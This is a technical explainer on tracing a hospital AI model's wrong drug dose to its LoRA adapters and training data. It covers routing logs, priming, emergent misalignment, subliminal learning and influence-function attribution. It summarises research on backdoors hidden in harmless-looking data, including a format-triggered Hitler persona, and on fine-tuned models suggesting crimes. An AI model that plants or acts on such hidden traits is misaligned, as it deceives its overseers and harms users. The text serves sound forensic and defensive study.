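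An investigator should therefore test the exact version that gave the wrong answer. If the hospital used a merged model, testing the original adapters separately may not reproduce the error, or may reproduce it at a different rate. A better test is to merge every adapter except the suspect one into a fresh copy of the base model, using the same merging method and number format.

### What a routing log adds

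Some systems keep a large collection of adapters and choose among them for each input, a process called routing. Lee, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA on the Go*, built one with 260 adapters. It first runs the model once with all of them attached and measures how strongly each responds in the model's last block of layers. In one version, the score sᵢ is the length of the adapter's output vector. The system then keeps the 20 highest-scoring adapters and gives each a weight:

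$$w_i = \frac{s_i}{\text{sum of the 20 scores}}$$

A log of these choices would reduce the candidates for any one answer from 260 adapters to 20. But 20 adapters still have more than a million combinations, so the investigator would have to test a sample of them.

*MoLora* (Shah and Wagle, 2026) chooses adapters separately for each token. A small trained network scores the adapters, and the system mixes the few with the highest scores. A log could then record that the discharge-letter adapter was active when the assistant wrote "8,000", but this would not prove that that adapter caused the error, because a different one may have introduced the wrong figure several sentences earlier.

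Detailed logs can become large. *LoRAWeaver* (2026) chooses adapters separately at 64 places in a 7-billion-parameter model. If a system repeated this for every token, a 500-token answer would involve 32,000 choices.

An adapter can also have a high weight in the log without having caused the error. In the system of Lee and colleagues, a high weight means that the adapter produced a large output, which may not have affected the dose. We also can't tell from the log why the system chose that adapter. *RouterInterp* (2026) studied routing in models made up of many expert networks and found that explaining what an expert did required combining several concepts.

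The investigator still has to remove the suspected adapter and ask the question again. If the system selects adapters again, another one replaces it, just as the next-ranked note does in a memory search. To measure what the suspected adapter contributed to the original answer, the investigator can set its weight to zero and keep the other adapters and their weights fixed. This is possible only if the system logged the weights as well as the adapters' names.

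## Can the responsible training examples look unrelated to the error?

Yes. Researchers have made a model suggest robbing a bank by training it on bad car advice, and made another favour owls by training it on lists of numbers. Searching the training data for text that resembles the error would miss both causes.

Suppose the hospital has switched its adapters on and off and found that the discharge-letter adapter causes the wrong dose. That adapter learned from several thousand examples, and a search for "8,000" may find one that matches the error without having caused it. The search may also miss the real cause, because an example can affect the model's answers on very different subjects.

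### One new fact in the wrong places

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied an effect they call priming, in which a word from a newly learned text turns up in answers about other things. One of their texts was an invented passage about hurricanes that ended by linking joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also described sand, human skin and polluted water as vermilion.

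The researchers had a language model write 1,320 texts around 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The texts ranged from plain true statements to randomly shuffled words. In each run, they slipped a single text into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training material. They then gave the model unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as the start of a sentence about the colour of sand, and calculated a priming score:

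$$S = \text{average over prompts of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword})}$$

A score of 1 means no change. Because the score is a ratio, a word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100, although users would hardly ever see it. But the models also wrote the keywords more often.

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in its context before training. Priming occurred when that probability was below about one in a thousand, with very little above that threshold. The pattern held for three families of models and appeared after only three training exposures to a text.

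The hospital could use this to rank the training texts it suspects. For each text that contains "8,000", it would check how low a probability the base model gives the number there. A reader would probably skip a true story about a racehorse that received 8,000 milligrams of some drug, because it has nothing to do with paracetamol for adults, but the number's low probability makes the story worth testing. Sun and colleagues tested words rather than doses, so this use is only a guess.

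They also found two ways to reduce priming. The first is to rewrite the text so that intermediate sentences lead up to the surprising word. For the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this cut the score by a median of 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama models. This result is also the best evidence that surprise causes priming, since the content stayed the same and other kinds of rewriting helped less. The second is to discard the largest 8% of the weight changes, which cut priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96% while the model still learned the text. Sun and colleagues can't explain why the second method works, or why priming happens at all. Both methods have to be applied during training, so they don't help to trace an error in a finished adapter.

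### Narrow bad examples and broad bad conduct

In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general, so an error may share nothing with the examples that caused it, whereas in priming the two share at least one word. Researchers first reported emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned on insecure computer code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result with GPT-4o and 6,000 programming requests. They then built similar datasets of advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong version for each field. They tested the models on 44 questions that might draw out malicious or illegal suggestions. Models trained on any of the wrong datasets gave misaligned answers, unlike those trained on the correct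 ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Anyone reading the data would notice the obviously wrong answers, such as advice never to see a doctor. Training on the subtly wrong answers, which are more technical and look more plausible, caused slightly more misalignment. A mechanic might spot the faulty car advice, but someone investigating a wrong drug dose probably wouldn't think to have a mechanic check the data.

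The bad examples can also be a minority. With 6,000 examples in total, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, while for code, 75% of the examples had to be bad.

Wang and colleagues think the explanation lies in the base model, whose original training data contained many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the patterns behind a malicious character because this makes bad advice more probable, and the model picks up the character's other habits too. As evidence, they found an activation pattern associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment of the fine-tuned models.

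*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced similar patterns in four open models to web documents about villains and domination, so part of the cause may predate the adapter. But fine-tuning on those documents did not produce emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers with the same content did. Nobody has yet retrained a base model without the documents to confirm their role.

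The link between insecure code and harmful answers is partly visible in the gradients. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored code examples by how closely their gradients matched those of a misaligned model's harmful answers. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 60% of the time for one model and 87% for another, compared with 50% by chance.

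### Harmless facts that add up to a character

Experts who checked every training example could in principle find the subtly wrong advice, but checking would not help if every example were acceptable.

In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the answer is an obsolete 19th-century name. The model then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century. It gave the number of US states as 38 and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The researchers call this weird generalisation.

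A more dangerous version used 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Each fact is harmless and doesn't identify him by itself. After fine-tuning on them, the model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. To hide the effect, the researchers gave the 90 facts a distinctive format and mixed them into a dataset that was 97% ordinary, well-behaved examples. The persona then appeared only when a prompt used that format.

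Someone who read the 90 facts together might recognise the man, but a filter that judges one example at a time has no basis for flagging any of them. Betley and colleagues did not test whether existing tools for finding suspicious data would detect these datasets.

Their proposed explanation treats fine-tuning as roughly a choice between characters:

$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid \text{character}) \times P(\text{character})$$

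With some invented numbers, suppose the starting probabilities are 98.9% for a modern assistant, 1% for a speaker who is from the 19th century on every subject, and 0.1% for one who is old-fashioned only about birds. The modern assistant gives an old bird name one time in ten, and the other two always do. The table shows how the probabilities change as old names accumulate:

| Old names seen | Modern assistant | 19th century on every subject | Old-fashioned only about birds |
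|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 83.4% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 90.9% | 9.1% |

The generally old-fashioned speaker and the one who is old-fashioned only about birds fit the data equally well, so the first stays ten times as likely as the second. Betley and colleagues suggest that the first starts out more likely because the original training data contained many 19th-century speakers and none who were old-fashioned only about birds. Fine-tuning does not literally calculate these probabilities, and the researchers say they can explain such results afterwards but have no general theory for predicting them.

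The hospital could run into this by accident if its discharge-letter data came mostly from the 1970s. Every letter might be an accurate copy of a good letter, but the adapter might make the assistant follow that decade's medical practice. An investigator should therefore check both whether each example is correct and what the examples have in common, including their dates and sources.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

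The greatest distance between data and behaviour occurs in subliminal learning, where the data have no visible connection with the behaviour at all. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers instruct a language model, called the teacher, to love owls, and ask it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model, called the student, on the remaining lists.
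4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026) did this in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* with a Gemma and a Llama model, using 30,000 lists per animal. The students reliably came to prefer the teacher's animal, and some of the Llama students named it almost every time. An investigator who read all 30,000 lists from the owl-loving teacher would find no mention of owls. In one list, for example, the teacher repeated the five numbers it had received and added 43, 19, 582, 291 and 857.

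The instruction to love owls must change the teacher's numbers slightly, or the student would have nothing to learn from. The change could reflect meaning. A teacher that loves cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Or the weights might happen to link owls with certain numbers for no reason a person could understand.

To decide between these explanations, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the model's weights and used the same noisy copy for the teacher and the student. The noise should have weakened the effect if it came from meaning in the numbers, because it would obscure that meaning, but strengthened it if it came from accidental connections, because it would create more of them. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, which supports accidental connections as the explanation.

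That explanation also accounts for two earlier findings. Shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, and the student usually has to start from the same weights as the teacher, since a different model has different accidental connections. But Hadley and Gultepe ran only one version of the noise test, on two fairly small models, and they acknowledge that it doesn't prove such connections are the main cause in ordinary models.

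*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues instead that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that pushes a model's activations towards a concept when added to them. Hadley and Gultepe found such a vector in the students only when they had used one to give the teacher its preference. When they used a written instruction, the students still acquired the preference, but no such vector appeared.

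Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, argues that subliminal learning has no single mechanism, and that a check that works for one kind of hidden signal can give false reassurance about another. In one experiment, Madl removed a company's name from everything the student was trained to match. The student's probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting level, because words with similar output weights carried the preference. Deleting every mention of a suspect name from the hospital's data would therefore not guarantee removing its influence.

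The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. One student named the wolf in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with none. A hospital that uses LoRA adapters could still be affected. An investigator should test the assistant with the same system prompt it had when it made the error, since the fault may not appear without it.

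Even the student model's behaviour can suggest the wrong cause. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher model one of 30 colours, cities or animals to love, then measured how training changed the student's probability of naming each of the 30. In 678 of 900 cases (75%), the probability of some other answer rose more than that of the teacher's favourite. For example, when the teacher loved emerald, the student's probability of naming green could rise more than its probability of naming emerald.

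One teacher instructed to love vermilion raised the student's log-probability of answering "red" by 10.89, which multiplied the probability by about 54,000. The log-probability of "scarlet" rose by 6.21, a factor of about 500, and that of "vermilion" itself by only 0.16, a factor of 1.2. These factors are large partly because most colours started out as very improbable answers. Still, an investigator who saw the student answering "red" more often and looked for a teacher instructed to love red would not find one. The strong gains were usually among similar answers, so the search should include answers similar to the error.

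For data like this, records of how it was made are more useful than the text itself. If the hospital used another copy of its base model to write practice letters, it should keep the exact instructions it gave that copy, because they may be the only readable evidence of what a model learns from the letters.

### Causes spread over thousands of examples

An example can be hard to recognise and still be the whole cause. The vermilion passage was the only text the researchers added, and leaving it out would have prevented the effect. The 208 bird names, by contrast, are redundant causes. In the invented calculation above, the result is the same after 207 names as after 208, so no single name is decisive.

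Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, measured how far this goes in emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. They then retrained it on different parts of the data:

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
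| All 5,900 examples | about 45% |
| Without a random 20% | about 45% |
| Without the 20% judged most influential | about 40% |
| Without the 20% judged least influential | almost 55% |
| A random 5% only | slightly more than with all the data |

The examples differ in their effects, since removing different fifths of the data moves the rate in opposite directions. But they are highly redundant. Five per cent of the data is 295 examples, so the dataset contains about twenty separate groups that would each produce roughly the full effect, and deleting a random 95% would still leave a misaligned model. As with the thousand weight edits, each example contributes very little, on average less than 0.01 percentage points.

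In subliminal learning, the cause is spread across many training examples for a different reason. Each list of numbers carries a tiny part of the signal and a lot of chance variation. Suppose a preference for owls makes the teacher model write the digit 7 in 11% of places instead of 10%. In 100 digits, we would expect 11 sevens instead of 10, but chance alone typically moves the count by 3. In 10,000 digits, we would expect 1,100 instead of 1,000, and chance typically moves the count by only 30. The excess is then easy to detect, but no particular 7 is responsible for it.

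Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, tested this account. They gave the teacher its preference with a known steering vector Δ and checked how closely the student recovered it. When the student saw the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, a few hundred lists were enough to recover the vector almost exactly. When it saw only the numbers that the teacher had happened to pick, tens of thousands of lists gave a clearly worse result. A few hundred lists therefore contain enough information, and the rest are needed to average out chance. For N training tokens, the direction of the first training step is approximately

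$$F\Delta - \xi_N, \qquad \text{Cov}(\xi_N) \approx \frac{F}{N}$$

The matrix F describes how strongly a change in each direction affects the predicted numbers, and ξ is the error due to chance. Using four times as many tokens halves the typical error. This error is already small in the first step, but some parts of Δ hardly affect the predicted numbers. Training takes many steps to recover those parts, and these steps magnify the error in them.

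Since no single example is to blame, it can be more useful to ask what a model learns from the whole dataset. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method that searches for a written instruction that would explain the data. The researchers tested it on ordinary preference data, pairs of answers with one marked as better. They picked the 25,000 pairs, out of 740,000, that best fitted a hidden instruction to be sycophantic or malicious. Training on these pairs increased the trait, and the method recovered instructions that reflected it. The hospital could learn from such a result that its letters make the model careless with doses, but not which letters are responsible.

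It is then more practical to attribute the error to a batch of examples, such as all the letters from one department or all the examples that one model wrote. Adapters are small enough that the hospital can retrain one several times on different batches. Leaving out one batch at a time can miss a cause if another batch produces the same error, as can happen with whole adapters. Training on each batch alone can also miss a cause. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with little effect alone can create a hidden fault once clean data are added. The hospital therefore has to test the batches in combination.

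## How well do influence functions find the training examples behind a behaviour?

Influence functions usually pick out relevant training examples much more often than random selection would. But when the behaviour is stating a fact, most of the top-ranked examples do not state that fact. When researchers delete the top-ranked examples and retrain the model, the behaviour often changes no more than it does after they delete random ones.

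Suppose the hospital trained its discharge-letter adapter on 5,000 examples. Measuring the effect of leaving out each one would take 5,000 more training runs, whereas an influence function estimates all these effects from the finished adapter.

### Deriving the formula

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to see how far a single data point can move an estimate, and Koh and Liang adapted them to machine learning in 2017. The derivation that Sindlinger and colleagues give has five steps:

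1. Let θ stand for all the trainable weights and L(z, θ) for the loss on example z. Training on N examples looks for the weights θ\* with the lowest average loss. The average gradient is zero there, because otherwise a small step would lower the loss further.
2. Add a small extra amount of one example, ε L(z, θ), to the average. Setting ε to −1/N cancels that example's share, which is the same as removing it.
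3. Each value of ε has its own minimum, θ(ε), and the gradient is zero there too:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla L(z_i, \theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z, \theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

4. Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how fast the minimum moves:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

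5. Following that straight line as far as ε = −1/N gives an estimate of the weights without the example:

$$\theta_{-z} \approx \theta^* + \frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

The matrix H is the Hessian, which contains the second derivatives of the average loss. It describes the curvature of the loss, or how the slope (the gradient) changes as the weights move. Curvature matters because the same push moves the weights further where the loss curves less.

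To get from weights to an answer, let q be the nurse's question together with the wrong answer, "8,000". Multiplying the change in the weights by the gradient for q gives

$$\text{change in } L(q) \text{ if } z \text{ is removed} \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

If this is positive, removing z would make the wrong answer less likely, so z supported it.

### Removing 9 from 1, 2 and 9

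The simplest possible model has one weight, θ, which serves as an estimate for the numbers 1, 2 and 9. With the loss ½(θ − x)², the best estimate is the mean, 4. The gradient for the number 9 is 4 − 9 = −5. The second derivative is 1 for every number, so H = 1. The formula therefore predicts that removing 9 moves the estimate to

$$4 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 1\times(-5) = 2.33$$

The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the formula gets the direction of the change right but only two-thirds of its size. It falls short because H still includes the curvature that the number 9 contributed. Without that contribution, the curvature is 2/3, and dividing by 2/3 gives the correct change of −2.5. This particular error shrinks as the data grow, and with 3,000 numbers the formula would fall short by only 0.03%. Even with three numbers, the ranking is correct, because the formula gives two-thirds of the true change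 for removing any of them.

The predictions are less accurate when several examples are removed together. Removing both 2 and 9 leaves only the 1, so the estimate falls by 3. The separate predictions for the two numbers, +0.67 and −1.67, add up to a fall of only 1.

The last step, from weights to loss, can even get the sign wrong. Suppose the test case is the number 3 and the current estimate is 4, which gives a loss of 0.5. The formula predicts that removing 9 from the training data lowers this loss by 1.67, which is impossible because the loss can't fall below zero. Removing 9 actually moves the estimate past 3 to 1.5, and the loss rises to 1.125.

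### What the repaired formula estimates

The derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached a true minimum, that the Hessian has an inverse, and that removing an example changes the model only slightly. The first two assumptions usually fail for neural networks, and the third can fail when a large group of examples is removed.

Influence functions assume that training reached a minimum of the loss and that the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, has an inverse. Developers often stop training before the minimum to save computation or avoid overfitting. The Hessian has no inverse if the weights can move in some direction without changing the slope of the loss. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *DataInf* that a common substitute for the Hessian, built from the gradients of the training examples, has no inverse when there are more weights than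 examples. A rank-8 adapter for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 weights, far more than the hospital's 5,000 examples.

The usual fix is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which keeps the curvature of the loss in the model's outputs but treats those outputs as a linear function of the weights. Researchers then add a small positive number λ to the diagonal of G, a step called damping, so that G + λI always has an inverse.

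But the repair also changes what the formula estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence scores with real retraining and split the mismatch into five parts, three of which accounted for most of it. First, the formula describes further training from the finished model, whereas leave-one-out training starts from scratch. Second, damping keeps the weights close to their present values. Third, if the model had not reached its minimum, retraining also lets it improve in ways unrelated to the missing example. The other two parts, the linear approximation and numerical error, were at least ten times smaller for most of the networks.

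Bae and colleagues therefore argue that influence functions give good answers to a different question. The repaired formula approximates what they call the proximal Bregman response function, the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\bigl(f(\theta, x_i),\, f(\theta_s, x_i)\bigr) \;-\; \varepsilon\, L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta - \theta_s\rVert^2$$

θₛ is the finished model, and D, the Bregman divergence, measures how far a prediction has moved from the one θₛ makes. The middle term pushes the model to do worse on example z. The other two terms keep its predictions and weights close to those of θₛ. *Steering by Influence* (2026) calls the repaired formula exact for this quantity, which is true when ε is infinitely small. The error from the straight-line approximation returns when the formula is used to predict the effect of removing z entirely.

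This defence is now standard. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the new target for large models, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) introduces it after noting that the original form performs poorly in practice. For the hospital, the new target is closer to removing an example's effect from the current adapter than to never having trained on that example. It therefore suits repair better than assigning responsibility.

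### Approximating the curvature

Even the Gauss-Newton matrix is far too large to compute. For one 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, it would have 281 trillion entries. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three ways to avoid computing it.

Gradient similarity ignores curvature by setting H to the identity matrix. The score then depends only on whether the training example and the question push the weights in the same direction. This method needs the least computation.

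K-FAC handles each layer separately and uses the structure of its gradient. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is a column times a row, made from the activation that enters the layer and the gradient of the loss at its output. If these two are statistically independent, the large curvature matrix splits into two small ones:

$$F \approx A \otimes S$$

The matrix A contains the average products of pairs of input activations, S contains the same for output gradients, and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies the whole second matrix by each entry of the first. For the 4,096 by 4,096 example, A and S together have about 34 million entries, while the full curvature matrix would have 281 trillion. EK-FAC makes another pass over the data to correct K-FAC's estimates of the curvature along its main directions. In a smaller test by Sindlinger and colleagues, this correction barely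 changed the results.

TrackStar, the method Chang and colleagues used for their tracing results, compresses the gradients by multiplying them by random matrices, which roughly preserves their similarities. It then estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients of both training texts and questions. Including the questions lets it give less weight to directions that nearly all of them share, such as those reflecting their common wording.

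### Following the training run

Another family of methods avoids the assumption of a minimum by going back through the steps of training. The simplest, TracIn, looks at each step at which the model trained on example z and adds up the products of the two gradients:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla L(q, \theta_t)^{\top}\, \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

The learning rate ηₜ sets the size of step t. TracIn leaves out what later training does to the effect of an early example. More complete methods include it. If the example appeared at step s of a run of T steps, they estimate the effect of leaving it out as

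$$\eta_s\,\nabla L(q, \theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I - \eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla L(z, \theta_s)$$

Each factor in the brackets describes how one later step shrinks or redirects the change that the example made.

This formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train most modern models with AdamW, which averages past gradients and adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version for AdamW. They tested both versions by leaving an example out of one training step, rerunning the rest of the training and measuring the real effect. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and real effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

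| Model and training data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B), instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the wrong optimiser in the formula roughly halves the correlation. A high learning rate also reduces accuracy, because larger steps depart further from the straight-line approximation and the error builds up over the rest of the run. In tests with small image classifiers, the AdamW version ranked the examples in the last few steps almost perfectly, but ranked those in early steps much less well. These methods would therefore be more likely to miss the bad example if it came early in the hospital's training run. They also require a record of the run, including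 the order of the examples, which the hospital may not have kept.

### What the adapter's gradients leave out

Influence functions take much less computation on an adapter because it has few weights. DataInf, a method by Kwon and colleagues, takes advantage of this with a shortcut. The exact formula averages a matrix over all the training examples and then inverts the average. DataInf inverts each example's matrix first, using a simple formula, and then averages the inverses. For a layer with D weights, the largest part of the exact method's computation grows with D³, while DataInf's computation grows with D.

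Inverting before averaging changes the answer. Suppose there is one weight, two examples with gradients 1 and 3, and damping of 1. The average squared gradient is 5, so the exact inverse is 1/(5 + 1) = 0.17. DataInf averages 1/(1 + 1) and 1/(9 + 1) and gets 0.30. Kwon and colleagues proved that the error is at most proportional to D², so they recommend the method for small adapters. In tests on a RoBERTa text classifier with LoRA ranks of 1, 2 and 4, DataInf came closer to the exact scores than two rival methods, but it generally became less accurate as the rank rose.

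LESS drops the curvature altogether. *Influcoder* (2026) describes the LESS score as the cosine similarity between two gradients, computed only for the LoRA weights. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a gradient, so an unusual example with a very large gradient can't dominate the ranking. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) ran LESS for comparisons on LoRA models, compressing each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

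*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) introduced LoGra, which keeps a curvature correction but first projects each layer's gradient onto a much smaller matrix. It matched methods that need more computation in tests that removed data and retrained the model. Storing even these small matrices for every example takes a lot of space when the dataset is large. *LoRIF* (2026) reduces the storage by keeping each matrix as a column and a row, since most gradients are close to the product of the two. Reddy and colleagues report that this takes 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024, and that the method has been applied to models with 70 billion parameters.

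Comparing only the adapter's gradients loses some information. Let M be the gradient for the full weight matrix. The gradients for the two adapter factors are

$$\nabla_B L = MA^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_A L = B^{\top}M$$

With a rank of 8, these gradients only capture M along eight directions on each side, so two training examples that differ only in other directions have the same adapter gradients. This matters less if the adapter caused the error, because the adapter could only learn along the directions available to it. But A and B change during training, so gradients from the finished adapter may not show what an early example did. They also give no information about the texts used to train the base model.

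Rescaling the adapter's two factors can also change how scores without a curvature correction rank the suspected training examples, even though the model stays the same. Kim found the same weakness in gradient scores for a model's components.

### Grammar is easier to trace than facts

Sindlinger and colleagues tested pairs of GPT-2 models, one trained on a full corpus of up to 5.6 billion tokens and the other on a filtered copy. They filtered out four grammatical patterns and several thousand facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For each test item that only the model trained on the full corpus got right, they ranked about five million training sentences and checked the top ten.

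The training sentences were ranked by their influence on the right version of a sentence ("The boy hurt himself") minus their influence on a wrong version ("The boy hurt herself"). For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the same pattern. The best results were at most 51% for two other patterns, the word order of certain questions and words such as "anymore", and only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, at most 35% of the top ten named both parts of the fact in a model trained on a general corpus, and at most 26% did in one trained on Wikipedia. That is far better than random choice from five million sentences, but most of the top ten still didn't state the fact.

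K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. Ordinary word search found the reflexives perfectly and matched the best influence method on question word order. It did worse on facts, where the contrast put it at a disadvantage. The right and wrong versions differed only in the answer, so word search could look only for that. It improved substantially without the contrast.

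Since the hospital knows the right dose, it could also use a contrast, scoring each training example by its influence on "8,000" minus its influence on "4,000". This would cancel much of the influence that the two answers share. For reflexives and words such as "anymore", the ranking did not work well without such a contrast.

With K-FAC, 66% of the top ten sentences for facts in the Wikipedia model named only one part of the fact, such as Paris but not France, and 19% named both. Some of the rest expressed the same relation about something else, such as another country's capital.

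Such sentences may still be real causes, because removing the sentences that stated a fact usually didn't stop a model from getting it right. The model trained on all of Wikipedia got about 660 of the 3,221 facts that appeared often enough in its corpus right. The filtered model lost 261 of these and kept about 400. There are several likely reasons. The filter removed every sentence it found that named both parts of a fact, but it kept sentences with only one part if that name was very common, like France. It also missed some alternative names. And earlier research suggests that models can get a fact right by using the most common answers to such questions, or related facts. A person's surname, for example, might be enough to predict their birthplace.

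The model even learned about 160 facts, by the same calculation, when the sentences were removed. With most mentions of Warsaw gone, for example, Warsaw was no longer a competing answer to Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

It is therefore unclear how many of the one-name sentences were errors of the method, and Sindlinger and colleagues did not test this by removing them separately. At least some probably were, since about 22% of the top sentences had no verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight. They trained each model only once, and larger models may behave differently.

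### Well-learned examples can be hard to find

Facts in a natural corpus have many partial sources, but the methods also struggle when the sources are known exactly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained LoRA adapters for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on planted documents about invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned these facts only from those documents.

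When one document taught each fact, a method called TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%, and the other gradient methods stayed below 35%. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the test question reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero. Word search did well in all these tests because each function had a unique name.

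Yu and colleagues found two causes. A document's score averages over all its tokens, although only a few state the fact, so the irrelevant ones drown out the signal. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the loss is −log p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). Their gradients differ only by a factor:

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

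At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is 1% of the log-odds gradient. So if the adapter has learned a bad example well enough to predict "8,000" confidently, that decisive token contributes almost nothing to the example's score.

Both problems are easy to fix. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the simplest gradient method found 1% of the right documents. Scoring only the ten strongest tokens in each document raised this to 30%, and using the log-odds gradient alone raised it to 35%. With both changes, the method found all the right documents. Across all the tests, the six methods to which both changes applied improved by an average of between 35 and 72 percentage points.

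The researchers then checked the log-odds gradient on an existing set of facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. The resulting drop in accuracy grew from 8% to 40% with TRAK, and from 30% to 46% with EK-FAC and both changes. This is good evidence that the documents mattered, and that part of the methods' poor record came from a flaw that can be fixed. But all the answers in the main tests were a single token long, and the best number of tokens to keep varied between tasks. The hospital would have no known answers to use in choosing that number.

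### Different methods name different suspects

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 LoRA fine-tunes made from seven base models and five datasets. Four methods used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used separate text-embedding models and three used shared words. For each fine-tune, every method ranked the same 1,000 training documents.

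Different families of methods produced rankings with little in common, and the rankings from gradients and text embeddings were almost uncorrelated. Even the gradient methods agreed less than expected. Adding the Hessian correction to plain gradient similarity produced a ranking with almost no overall correlation to the uncorrected one.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. For methods in the same family, the predictions were often more than 75% accurate, compared with 50% by chance, and they conclude that such methods are partly interchangeable. However, the test is lenient because it fits a separate weight for each question and allows that weight to be negative, so a method that ranks the documents in exactly the reverse order would also pass. They did not retrain any models without the top-ranked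 documents, so the study can't show which methods were right.

The choice of test can also change which method looks best. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) briefly trained one copy of a model towards its own answer and another away from it, then looked for the training texts whose loss differed most between the two copies. To score a method, they gave the original model one training step on the method's top texts and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. On Wikipedia text, with ten texts per method, random texts changed it by 8.8%, TrackStar's by 8.9%, those from word search by 57% and those from the new method by 78%.

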